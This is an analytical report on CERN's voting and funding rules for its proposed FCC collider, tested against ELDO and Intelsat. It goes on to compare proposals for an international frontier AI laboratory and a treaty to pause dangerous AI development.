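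Twenty of CERN's 25 members also belong to the EU, so they would help fund any EU contribution to the collider. EU money would mainly relieve the other five, which pay 24% of CERN's contributions, including 15% from Britain. Germany is the largest contributor to both budgets, and it can veto the EU's long-term budget but has no veto in CERN's Council. The German government's *Statement of Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Austria, Finland, and Sweden* calls for an "affordable and viable" EU budget while governments are cutting their spending at home. The collider could still receive EU money, but research will have to compete with defence and other priorities. The draft EU budget also ends in 2034, a year or two after construction would begin.

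France and Switzerland have the most leverage of any possible funders, regardless of how much they pay. The tunnel cannot go elsewhere without a new design, so either government could stop the project by refusing permission. The other members can ask the hosts for extra money, as Germany and Britain did in the 1990s, but they can hardly threaten to build the collider in another country.

**Non-members.** Daniela Bortoletto, a physicist at Oxford, told Physics Today that participation by China, Japan, the United States and the EU could be crucial. China has its own design for a similar collider, but the government left it out of its plan for 2026–2030. Yifang Wang, who leads the Chinese project, wants the government to join the FCC instead. If CERN has not approved its collider by 2029, China's physicists will again seek approval for their own. The physicists could influence CERN's timetable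 without paying anything, because a long delay might leave CERN with a competitor instead of a partner.

However, Chinese participation would fit poorly with the argument CERN made to the EU. The 2025 brochure warned that Europe would probably lose its lead in particle physics if China built its collider first. A government that helps pay for CERN's collider in order to stay ahead of China may not want China as a major partner in it.

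Funders without a vote could together pay more than any member. If they provided CHF 4.5 billion, they would cover 29% of the cost. Germany, the largest contributor among the members, would pay about CHF 2.2 billion of the rest, or 14% of the total.

### Which votes the collider needs

The Council will need the votes of 17 of its 25 members to approve the collider, as it does for any new programme or change to an existing one. The Finance Committee votes first, and the majority it needs depends on how CERN classifies the collider.

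The collider probably counts as a project outside the Medium-Term Plan. The plan that the Council considered in June 2026 covers 2027–2031, and construction would start in 2032 at the earliest. By June 2028, the new plan would normally cover 2029–2033, so management could include the first year or two of construction, but most of the spending would still fall later. A project outside the plan needs the support of two-thirds of all member states in the committee, as well as the 70% financial majority. If CERN included the collider in the plan instead, the project would need the same financial majority but only a simple majority of the states voting.

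Germany's opposition would therefore matter under either classification if Germany found partners. The six governments that signed the statement on the EU budget pay 33.3% of CERN's contributions in 2026, enough to deny the collider the committee's recommendation. They have not formed a bloc at CERN, and their statement is about a different budget. But their combined share shows that Germany could block the recommendation with the support of mid-sized contributors, without Britain, France or Italy. In the Council, the same six would be three votes short of blocking the project.

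The Council could overrule the committee after a second refusal. It could also wait for Germany, as it did in 1994, but waiting is riskier when donors, the EU and China have their own timetables.

Another open question is whether a state could decline to take part. If the Council makes the collider part of the basic programme, as it did with the LHC, Germany could avoid paying only by leaving CERN. If the collider becomes a separate programme, Germany could stay out, which would raise the other members' bills for the collider by about 26%. The Council has been discussing possible governance models in closed session since at least June 2025, when management presented its work, and will take them up again in Tallinn.

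### Do equal votes make it easy to spend other people's money?

The 17 smallest payers could approve the collider in the Council. If outsiders contributed CHF 4.5 billion, these 17 states would pay about 16% of the cost. Estonia would pay roughly CHF 18 million over a decade or more, for a machine that costs almost a thousand times as much. A government in that position has little reason to examine the financing plan as closely as Germany has. Womersley (2024) argued in *Cern can't brush off German objections to flagship project* that such a blunt objection from the largest contributor should make CERN rethink.

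But a small state such as Estonia would pay about the same proportion of its national income for the collider as Germany would. Small states also benefit less in some ways, because they have fewer physicists to use the machine and fewer firms able to build parts of it. And the large contributors voted for the strategy too. If equal votes had produced the endorsement, the large contributors would probably have abstained or voted against it.

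The vote was easy mainly because it did not require anyone to pay anything. The difference between German physicists and the German ministry is a better guide to the coming dispute than the difference between large and small states. People who want to use the collider support it, while those who have to find the money want to see the plan first.

A country's size matters more if the project costs more or raises less than planned. CERN says its large projects have run less than 20% over budget. A 20% overrun on the FCC-ee would be about CHF 3.1 billion, and if the members had to cover it, Germany would owe an extra CHF 625 million and Estonia about CHF 5 million. Germany would also owe much more than Estonia if the members had to make up for a donor or the EU paying less than expected.

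Germany could make its support conditional on a spending limit, which the Council can later raise only if no participating state votes against the change. Germany could then veto cost increases, but so could every other participant, and a veto might leave CERN with a half-finished tunnel.

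## Why the arrangement has lasted, tested against ELDO and Intelsat

CERN has kept equal votes for more than seventy years, but a single case cannot show which of its features made it last. A treaty also obliges its members to pay. They work mainly on one site, in a field with little commercial or military value, and a single member has almost never paid more than a quarter of the budget. Any of these could explain CERN's survival just as well as the voting rule does.

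Two joint ventures of the 1960s had only some of these features. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), funded mostly by six of CERN's founding members, tried to build a rocket and collapsed. Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, tied votes to investment and lasted as an organisation of states until 2001.

### ELDO

ELDO began as a way to reuse Blue Streak, a missile on which Britain had spent about £65 million before cancelling it as a weapon in April 1960. Britain offered it to its neighbours as the first stage of a European satellite launcher. According to Krige and Russo's *A History of the European Space Agency, 1958–1987* (2000), Britain first proposed to divide the cost of £70 million as at CERN, by national income and with no state paying more than 25%. The smaller countries thought this too expensive, and France offered only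 15%. Britain raised its own offer to a third to keep the others interested. It then covered almost half of the shortfall when Austria, Denmark, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland stayed out.

Britain ended up with 38.79% of the cost of ELDO, France with 23.93%, West Germany with 22.01%, Italy with 9.78%, Belgium with 2.85% and the Netherlands with 2.64%. Australia, the seventh member, supplied its rocket range at Woomera instead of money.

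The large contributors also insisted that ELDO's yearly budget be approved by two-thirds of the states, and that those states pay at least 85% of the contributions. Any state that paid more than 15% could therefore block the budget, which gave Britain, France and Germany a veto each. Belgium and the Netherlands could block it on the financial count only with Italy's help, and the three together paid 15.27%, just over the share needed. At CERN, where the financial majority is 70%, no single state has a veto.

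ELDO also divided the work by country. Britain built the first stage of the rocket, France the second and Germany the third, while Italy built the test satellites. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organisation* (UK Treaty Series, 1964), each government could place the contracts for its own part using its usual procedures and charge the cost to ELDO. The secretariat in Paris had to make the parts fit together but did not control the firms that made them.

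In 1961 Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had helped to found CERN, warned that building a rocket's stages in different countries would lead to disputes if the stages did not fit together. He pointed out that at CERN, scientists and engineers from all the member states had designed the machines together, and firms had competed for the contracts. De Maria (1993) reports in *The history of ELDO* that Hermann Bondi, who later headed ELDO's sister organisation for space science, called ELDO's arrangement "clearly an impossible management structure".

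ELDO had planned ten launches by the end of 1965. The British first stage flew well on its own, but the complete rocket never put a satellite into orbit. By 1966 the estimated cost had about doubled. The governments had agreed only to discuss what to do if the £70 million ran out, so every overrun reopened the question of who should pay.

Britain also lost its main reason for belonging. Its prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had hoped the rocket would help the country join the European Common Market, but France vetoed British entry in January 1963, a year before ELDO's treaty took effect. In 1966 Britain threatened to withdraw and got its share of ELDO's costs cut to 27%. In April 1968 it announced that it would pay nothing beyond its existing commitments. France and Germany then paid for about 90% of an improved rocket, Europa 2, whose only launch failed on 5 November 1971.

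Britain gave formal notice on 26 September 1972 and left ELDO on 1 January 1973, according to the UK Parliament's record of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organisation*. That was about three months' notice, whereas a state leaving CERN has to pay for one to two more years. In 1975 the remaining governments agreed to merge ELDO with its sister organisation into the European Space Agency (ESA), whose convention took effect in 1980 (ESA, 2025).

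ELDO's sister organisation, the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), did much better. Its founders were scientists and science officials who had CERN in mind, while ELDO's delegates came mostly from ministries of aviation, finance and foreign affairs. ESRO placed its own contracts and had a scientific programme from the start. It launched seven science satellites, about half as many as planned, according to SpaceNews. ESRO copied so much of CERN that its success does not show which part mattered.

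### Intelsat

Some writers now propose Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project. The United States led it from the beginning through its member Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to develop satellite communications. In 1964 Comsat held 61% of the investment and 61% of the votes. The founding agreements let this share fall as new countries joined, but not below 50.6%. Comsat also managed the system. A Belgian Chamber of Representatives paper describes the early Intelsat as a consortium that could act only through Comsat, one of its members.

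An important decision in Intelsat needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's votes. Comsat, the largest member, started with 61%, so the threshold was 73.5%. Comsat needed the support of partners with another 12.5%, but the other members, with 39% between them, could decide nothing without it. European governments accepted these terms because they had little choice. American firms were far ahead, and Washington had indicated that there was room for only one international system.

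The founders had called these arrangements temporary, and the members negotiated permanent ones from 1969 to 1971. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* contains separate American papers on the assembly, the board and the manager, the three places where control was at stake. The negotiations produced the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), which was signed in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. It tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and ended Comsat's role as manager after a transition.

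Intelsat kept equal votes in two bodies. Each government had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, and each telecommunications organization that had invested had one in the Meeting of Signatories. But these two bodies mainly set general policy and gave their views. The Board of Governors decided what to buy and what to charge, and its members' votes depended on how much international traffic they sent through the system. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes.

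This is nearly the reverse of CERN, where the body with equal votes decides and the one that also counts money gives advice.

If the Board could not agree unanimously, a proposal could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors supported it, with two-thirds of the votes between them; or
- all but three of the governors supported it, however few votes they had.

An Intelsat member with 40% of the votes could stop a proposal from passing the first way, but it needed three other governors to stop it passing the second way as well. Blocking is easier in CERN's Finance Committee, where a proposal must pass both counts. Because Intelsat required only one, neither the largest investor nor a few small ones could block a proposal on their own.

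Because shares now followed use, the American share fell as other countries' traffic grew. It was roughly a quarter in the 1980s and a fifth by the late 1990s. Membership rose from 19 countries in 1964 to 109 in 1983.

By the 1990s, private satellite companies and undersea fibre-optic cables were competing with Intelsat. The members amended the treaty in November 2000 (Riigikogu, *Rahvusvahelist Satelliitsideorganisatsiooni INTELSAT käsitlev kokkulepe*, 2006). In July 2001 they transferred the satellites and the business to a private company, in which the former investors received shares. A small intergovernmental organisation remained to make sure the company kept serving poor and remote countries.

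### Testing the rival explanations

The table compares the three organisations as they started, except where it gives a later year. The row on departures assumes that the budget stays the same and that the remaining members cover the missing share in proportion to their own shares.

| | CERN | ELDO | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 23.84% (Britain and France, each) | 38.79% (Britain) | 61% (United States) |
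| Rise in the others' bills if that member left | 31% | 63% | 156% |
| Votes | Equal; financial majority in a committee since 1991 | Equal, with an 85% financial majority for the budget | By investment; equal in two bodies from 1973 |
| Basis of shares | National income | Negotiation | Expected use, then actual use from 1973 |
| Who placed the main contracts | CERN | National governments | Comsat, as manager |
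| Main users | Physicists | None firmly committed | Telephone companies and broadcasters |
| Outcome | Still running | Merged into ESA | Private company since 2001 |

Equal votes do not explain why CERN lasted and ELDO failed, because ELDO also gave each state one vote. Intelsat grew for decades while weighting votes on its most important decisions. Equal votes may have helped CERN keep its small members, who would otherwise have had little influence. But keeping small members could not have saved ELDO, which lost Britain, its largest contributor. Britain had only one of ELDO's seven votes, which gave it no reason to stay.

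The financial majority is also a weak explanation for CERN's survival. ELDO failed despite having a much stricter one than CERN's, and CERN had none from 1954 to 1991, when it survived the dispute over the 300 GeV accelerator and Britain's demand for a 25% cut. A budget veto lets a government block spending it dislikes, but it does not make the project worth paying for. The rule may still have made it easier for Germany and Britain to accept the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, so it could explain part of CERN's later stability.

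Treaty-bound payments alone do not explain why CERN's arrangement has lasted. ELDO's members were also bound by treaty, and all of them had to take part in the first rocket, yet Britain had its share rewritten within three years of the treaty taking effect. CERN recalculates shares by formula from national income, and Intelsat recalculated them from traffic, so a change in a member's circumstances did not usually require a new negotiation. ELDO had no such formula, so its members negotiated their percentages, and any of them could ask to negotiate again.

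Single sites and indivisible machines are often mentioned together, but comparing CERN with ELDO and Intelsat helps separate their effects. ELDO's rocket was as indivisible as an accelerator, which made things worse because a fault in one country's stage wasted everyone else's work. Intelsat's equipment had no single site, since its members owned ground stations around the world, yet its satellites worked. Like CERN, it had one manager who answered for the whole system and could choose the suppliers. Member states can build parts of a machine at home, as they have for CERN's colliders, provided that someone at the centre has the authority to reject a part that does not fit.

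CERN probably benefited from the low commercial and military value of its work, because a government that expects to profit from a technology wants its own firms to learn it. Germany joined ELDO partly to gain knowledge of rockets that the treaties of the 1950s had denied it, and De Maria links France's interest to its nuclear missile force. Each therefore had a reason to build a whole rocket stage at home, even if another arrangement would have produced a better rocket. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of ELDO because they were neutral and long-range missiles used the same technology. ELDO's treaty also restricted information in ways that CERN's does not. Member states could use the technical results freely, but could pass them to outsiders only if the Council agreed unanimously.

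Intelsat shows that a joint venture can survive when its work has commercial value. Its members earned money from the satellites, which gave them a reason to stay that no physics laboratory can offer. But commercial value also led the members to fight over control in the 1960s and later attracted private competitors, whereas CERN has never faced a company that could do its work more cheaply.

The unity of the scientific community also helped CERN last. Physicists wanted its accelerators and could not get them from anyone else. Many scientists opposed ELDO because they expected the rocket to take money from their research, and engineers doubted its design. ELDO's treaty did not specify what the rocket was supposed to launch, and American rockets could launch Europe's scientific satellites in the meantime. Intelsat had no scientists lobbying for it, but telephone companies used its satellites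 every day. Its survival suggests that an organisation is more likely to last if it has users, scientists or not, who would miss it immediately.

The last factor, a ceiling of about a quarter on the largest share, does not keep a state from leaving, but it limits the damage if one does. ELDO seems to show that a larger share makes an organisation fragile, since Britain paid well over a quarter and its retreat left a gap that the others struggled to fill. The United States paid 61% of Intelsat's costs, so its departure would have been far more damaging, but it had no reason to leave because it controlled the system and American industry received most of the early orders. Britain paid the most for ELDO without controlling it, and by 1963 it could not get the political reward it had wanted.

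In 1968 Britain refused further money for ELDO and, two months later, refused to join CERN's planned second laboratory. But it stayed in CERN's existing laboratory, which was already working. ELDO's treaty also let members stay out of later programmes, but ELDO had nothing finished for them to go on using.

The comparison cannot fully separate the effects of an organisation's rules from those of its technical success, whichever cases are chosen. ELDO's rockets failed, unlike CERN's accelerators, and governments might have gone on paying for a successful rocket under the same voting rules and even national contracts. The way ELDO organised the work caused part of the failure, but rockets of that period also often failed in countries with a single government and budget.

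The ELDO and Intelsat cases suggest that an arrangement like CERN's lasts more because of a central manager, committed users and a cost formula that adjusts automatically than because of any particular voting rule.

### Studies of many organisations

Intergovernmental organisations end fairly often, as ELDO did. Of 561 founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them lasted less than 20. The risk of ending falls after the first 30 years, so CERN passed the riskiest period in the 1980s.

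CERN has some features of organisations that last and lacks others. Technical and scientific organisations have been less likely to end than economic ones, perhaps because their work is useful and seldom politically sensitive. But European organisations have been about seven times as likely to end as global ones, though much of this difference comes from the two world wars and the 1930s, before CERN existed. Organisations with more members also last longer, but this may be because successful organisations attract members.

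These figures cannot settle the question about equal votes because they leave out voting rules, which are hard to compare between organisations founded a century or more apart. The count also lists both ELDO and ESRO as having ended by merging, although ELDO had failed and ESRO had become the core of their successor.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds in *What Kills International Organizations?* that outside shocks are a leading reason such organisations end. France's veto of British entry to the Common Market was an outside shock for ELDO, but its failed launches were not. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to end when a larger share of its members leave. However, organisations tend to survive when their region's dominant power leaves, which may be because dominant powers mostly belong to organisations that are sturdy anyway.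 Many of these states later return, often after reforms. Counting departing members can understate the danger when one member contributes far more than an equal share, as in ELDO, where one of seven members paid 39% of the cost.

Data on voting rules exist for 266 of the 334 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. These organisations either require unanimity, decide by majority with equal votes, or weight votes. Majority decisions with equal votes are the most common, so CERN's rule is not unusual.

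The choice of voting rule depends heavily on what an organisation does. Other things being equal, the probability of weighted votes is 76 percentage points higher for an international bank or fund and 30 points higher for an organisation that regulates a single commodity. Both need the states that have the money or the commodity to join, and those states can ask for more votes in return. Having a great power among the founders raises the probability of weighted votes by only 8 points. Security organisations are 48 points more likely to require unanimity. The probability of a unanimity rule also falls as the number of founding members rises, from about 50% with five to about 25% with 15 and close to zero with more than 40.

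Intelsat resembles the banks because it needed Comsat's money and technology. CERN needed Britain, France and Germany almost as much, but its founders protected those countries by limiting their contributions rather than giving them extra votes.

The data cover only the original voting rule in each organisation's highest body, so for CERN they would miss the financial majority. For the Intelsat of 1973 they could show equal votes, although a board with weighted votes made the decisions about money. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* treats the division of votes and the majority needed for a decision as separate choices, whereas the three groups combine them. CERN's equal votes would have a different effect if a simple majority could approve a collider.

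Weighted votes have a drawback even where they help to attract large contributors. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) finds that large economies can steer an organisation's resources towards favoured partners when votes depend on contributions, but finds no such pattern in more democratic bodies such as the United Nations. This finding does not show whether weighted votes affect how long an organisation lasts.

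Even complete data on organisations' voting rules and lifespans would be hard to interpret, because founders choose a rule to suit their circumstances. States probably accept equal votes more readily when the stakes are moderate and they trust one another, and those conditions would help an organisation last under almost any voting rule.

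## Proposals for a joint frontier AI laboratory

Most plans for states to build frontier AI together refer to CERN, but few adopt its rules. The two most specific about voting would give more votes to states that invest more. Others leave voting to later negotiations. Hardly any of the plans base contributions on national income, as CERN does.

### A European laboratory run by its members

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI that its member governments would control. Each state would nominate one political representative to the laboratory's highest body, the Member Representative Board. A supermajority would have to approve each nominee, whereas CERN's members choose their delegates freely.

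Petropoulos and colleagues suggest in a single sentence that votes on the board "could be partly weighted by each country's investment in CERN for AI" and that major decisions would require a weighted supermajority. They do not say how much of the vote would depend on investment or how large the supermajority would be. They also suggest that the European Commission might get a seat, to break ties.

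Suppose CERN applied such a rule to its 25 members, with half of the votes shared equally, half shared in proportion to their 2026 contributions, and two-thirds of the total needed for a decision. Germany would have 12.2% of the votes. Germany, Britain and France together would have 30.2%, so they would need a fourth state to block a decision. The 14 smallest contributors could also block one, whereas nine are enough to block a new programme in CERN's Council today. The rule would protect large contributors less than the financial majority in CERN's Finance Committee does, but it would apply in the body that makes the final decision.

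Strategic decisions, such as how to admit new members, could require two supermajorities, one among all members and one among the founders. This would protect the founders rather than the states that pay most, which CERN's double majority protects. A country that joined late could pay a great deal and still need the founders' consent to change the laboratory's direction.

The board would appoint the Executive Director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions to scale up or release a model, but would stay out of daily management. The Executive Director could appoint and dismiss the other directors, whereas at CERN the Council appoints them. CERN's members usually send both a scientist and an official, but Petropoulos and colleagues want only political representatives on the board. They expect AI to become so political that a neutral-looking board would encourage governments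 to use their influence behind the scenes.

Scientific advice would come from two boards of independent experts:

- The Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's most strategic work and publish parts of the results. It would also draft a plan for changing the governance itself, with triggers set in advance. If models became dangerous enough, for example, the laboratory might have to introduce security clearances or centralise its decisions.
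- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which programmes to expand and which models to release. It would help write the laboratory's safety and security rules and check that management followed them.

Members of the first board would propose their own successors, subject to the governments' approval. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee replaces its members in much the same way. But the committee has no comparable duty to audit the management, and CERN has no plan for rewriting its rules in an emergency.

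The Centre for Future Generations proposes that the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area found the laboratory together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and have access only to less sensitive research and cloud-based products. The Centre compares these tiers to CERN's members, associates and observers. At CERN, though, the tiers mainly determine who gets votes, jobs and contracts, since CERN publishes its results for everyone. The AI laboratory's board could suspend a member's vote, restrict its access or expel it, for instance for passing on technology without permission.

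The laboratory would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over the first three years, a figure taken from *CERN for AI*, which Juijn, Pataki and colleagues wrote for the same think tank in 2024. About €25 billion of this would pay for data centres. At €35 billion, the yearly cost would be about nine times what CERN's members pay in 2026. The EU, governments and companies would provide the first funds, and the laboratory could later earn money by licensing its models and renting out spare computing capacity.

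The plan contains no formula for dividing the cost among governments, so they would have to negotiate their shares, as ELDO's members did. They would have to renegotiate fairly soon, because AI chips last about four years on average. The Centre recommends long commitments and cites CERN, which it says binds members for at least seven years. That restriction ended in 1961, and a member can now leave with one to two years' notice.

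The Centre also rejects CERN's legal form because it considers a new treaty organisation too slow. It prefers a Joint Undertaking, which the EU can create under its existing treaties. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's public supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas CERN's founders needed more than two and a half years to get from their provisional agreement to a treaty in force. But EuroHPC has had trouble hiring, and EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff after a recruitment drive.

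### A single leading project

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made an earlier and more radical proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can.) The consortium would have been the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would have banned such work everywhere else. They deliberately left aside whether governments would accept the ban. CERN never had such a monopoly, and its members kept their own accelerators.

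In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a less exclusive civilian project that would pool the computing power and staff of many countries and companies. He would ideally have the United States lead it from the start, with close US intelligence allies joining early, along with countries essential to making chips, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He hopes every country would eventually take part, including China. The members would first build secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only after that combine their resources to make models much more capable.

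Brundage leaves the voting rules open, but wants riskier decisions to require wider agreement. A state with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the joint one while it caught up, and CERN's practice of deciding by consensus would make this especially easy. Brundage suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no rival project to protect.

Under Brundage's proposal, contributions would grow in steps. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its commitment to 3%. States and companies could also make promises that bind them only once enough others have joined. CERN's Convention had a similar condition for entering into force. The proposal is closer to CERN's rules on this point than on votes or money.

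Forethought, a research group, prefers Intelsat as a model because Intelsat's largest investor also had the most votes. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that AGI, unlike the physics at CERN, would be mainly a commercial technology, and that the United States would join only if it kept control. Weighted votes would give it that control, and supermajorities for important decisions would give its allies some influence. Forethought acknowledges that AGI would matter more to the military than communications satellites did, so governments would be less willing to share it, and that they have less experience of developing it. But the United States depends on its allies more than it did in the 1960s, especially for chips.

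The 2025 paper did not set any vote shares. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) fills them in:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 15% together |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10% |
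| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% |

Votes are allocated by equity, but companies get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has, so it could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing it for anyone to run, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

The draft treaty in the same document leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting equity counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions alone. With the founders' condition, it would always need five of the other eight founders. Either way, the United States could block any decision. The aim, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real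 influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. Forethought presents this as work in progress and does not plan to take it further.

Because votes alone might not restrain the United States, Forethought adds physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and every founder's leader would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could run it unless two-thirds of them agreed. If one government could use a switch on its own, New Zealand would have a stronger veto than any member has at CERN. CERN's rules contain no such safeguards, presumably because a state would gain little by seizing an accelerator.

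*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, also makes containment central. It compares a joint laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project" and looks to biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a guide to governance. It considers how the laboratory could prevent leaks and what it should do if it discovered a threat to global security. CERN, by contrast, has to make its results generally available. A containment laboratory mainly has to decide who may enter and what may leave, and its rules have to work for urgent decisions as well as for budgets.

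Two other proposals would not create a multilateral organisation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two countries to back a single laboratory together. With two members, equal votes would give each a veto over every decision. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to companies, encourage people around the world to buy shares in them, and have governments set the framework. That would avoid the years of negotiation a new organisation needs. But shareholders normally vote in proportion to what they own, so poor countries would have even less say than under Forethought's plan, which reserves some equity for them.

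### A partnership of middle powers

Countries that doubt they would have much say in an American-led project could also try to build their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers and data centres but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. The plan dates from November 2025, but it also circulated as a new proposal after KAIST, a South Korean university that took part, announced it in January 2026.

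The partnership would start far behind the United States in computing power. Abecassis and colleagues cite a count from October 2025 in which the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. They expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. They do not think the partnership has to match this, because companies such as China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral had come fairly close to the frontier with less money. They also propose that the partnership concentrate on reliability, which hospitals and banks may value more than a small gain in capability.

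Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. This evidence on talent is weaker than it looks, because it includes people who left long ago for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to move back. They acknowledge that the partnership would also still depend on American chips.

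The plan by Abecassis and colleagues has no voting rule. They leave that choice to the founders and ask only that the rule allow quick decisions, because long searches for consensus have delayed earlier joint projects. For funding, they refer to CERN's "proportional contribution model". Members would provide money, computing power, data or staff, and their access to the results would depend on how much they provided. At CERN, by contrast, a small payment does not reduce a member's access to the results. The proposed arrangement is closer to Intelsat's, in which members earned returns on their investment.

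### How much of CERN the proposals adopt

The next table sets CERN beside the four proposals that go furthest into votes, money or membership.

| | Votes | Money | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | One per state in the Council; a financial majority in the Finance Committee | By national income | 25 states; new ones need unanimous approval |
| European laboratory (Centre for Future Generations) | Partly by investment; a weighted supermajority for major decisions | From the EU, governments and companies, with no formula for states' shares | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada; a lower tier for others |
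| Pooled civilian project (Brundage) | Open; randomly chosen people for some decisions | Computing power and other resources, added in steps | United States and allies first, ideally all countries later |
| "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | By equity, with 52% for the United States; two-thirds for major decisions | Investment in return for equity and profits | Nine founders; other countries and companies can buy in |
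| Middle-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Open | Money, computing power, data or staff, with access scaled to match | Countries other than the United States and China |

The proposals mainly take from CERN the idea that states share an expensive facility and let experts run it. The European plan takes the most, adopting tiers of membership and the separation of governments from management. It departs from CERN on equal votes, public funding and the treaty.

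There are reasonable grounds for weighting votes. Britain and France could accept equal votes at CERN partly because the treaty also capped their share of the cost. Forethought assumes that the United States would provide more than half of the investment, in which case it would be unlikely to accept one vote in nine. Weighted votes are less obviously necessary in a laboratory funded by European countries or middle powers, where no single country would dominate the funding.

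### The European Union's "CERN for AI"

In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". At a summit in Paris in February 2025 she took credit for launching the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since applied the comparison to its AI gigafactories, a series of large computing centres, and to AI for Science, a programme that consists mostly of calls for proposals under Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund.

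The gigafactories are much larger than the EU's earlier AI Factories. Each is supposed to have more than 100,000 advanced chips, while the computing budget for one AI Factory site was limited to €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. In late 2025 the EU intended to have five gigafactories by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's own commitments to its gigafactories, AI Factories and public supercomputers at more than €20 billion.

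That is more than half of what the Centre for Future Generations had asked for. Juijn and colleagues also wanted most of the money to go into computing, at one to five sites. But they wanted the researchers to work together in a single place, which neither of the Commission's programmes provides.

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories called CAIRNE, accuse the Commission in Science|Business of "playing with words". They name six features that made CERN successful:

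1. It rests on a treaty between governments.
2. It is independent of industry, of individual countries and of bodies such as the Commission, and it takes only public money.
3. Each member sends both a political and a scientific delegate.
4. Its funding is large, stable and long-term.
5. People and equipment are together in one place.
6. Scientists come from all over Europe and take what they learn back home.

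The gigafactories and AI for Science lack the first, second and fifth of these, so the objection to the name is sound. But Europe may not need all six. CERN's funding, which was cut in 1996, was less stable than Hoos and Irgens suggest, and private donations may pay for part of its next collider. A laboratory can therefore resemble CERN without meeting every item on the list.

The list also leaves out equal votes and income-based contributions, so even the people who most want a faithful copy of CERN evidently do not regard these as the main reason it succeeded. Hoos also co-wrote the middle-power plan, which leaves the voting rule to the founders and allows for more than one main site.

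The Centre for Future Generations' proposed laboratory would not be a CERN by the same six tests either. It would be an EU body with company funding and a board of politicians, and the Commission might cast the deciding vote. The disagreement is partly about speed, because a treaty would make the laboratory more independent of the Commission but delay its creation.

### A laboratory or a treaty

A joint laboratory may also be the wrong goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI until they can continue without risking a catastrophe. People could keep using today's safe applications. Such an agreement needs inspections, because no government would stop if it had only its rivals' promises to rely on.

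Supporters of this treaty can object that a joint laboratory would compete with it for diplomats, technical experts and money. The laboratory would also give more governments a stake in building stronger AI. The European and middle-power plans would each add a developer without restraining the existing ones. Forethought accepts that its project would speed AI up, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. It considers this worthwhile if the project could then slow down or stop when necessary.

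In the main reply, Brundage argues that companies at similar levels of ability would find it hard to slow down, but a joint project far ahead of everyone else could spend more time on safety. Some of the project's early work, such as chips that report their location, would also help inspectors. Abecassis and colleagues add that countries with capable AI of their own would have more influence when governments negotiate international rules.

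The first reply depends on rivals staying behind, and that is difficult to ensure without inspections. Members of Forethought's proposed project would have to promise not to train models with more than 10^27 calculations without the project's approval, and to accept checks on what they train. MAGIC would have needed a worldwide ban. A laboratory that relies on a monopoly would need something very like a treaty with inspections, though such a treaty could work without a joint laboratory. If governments have time to negotiate only one, this favours the treaty.

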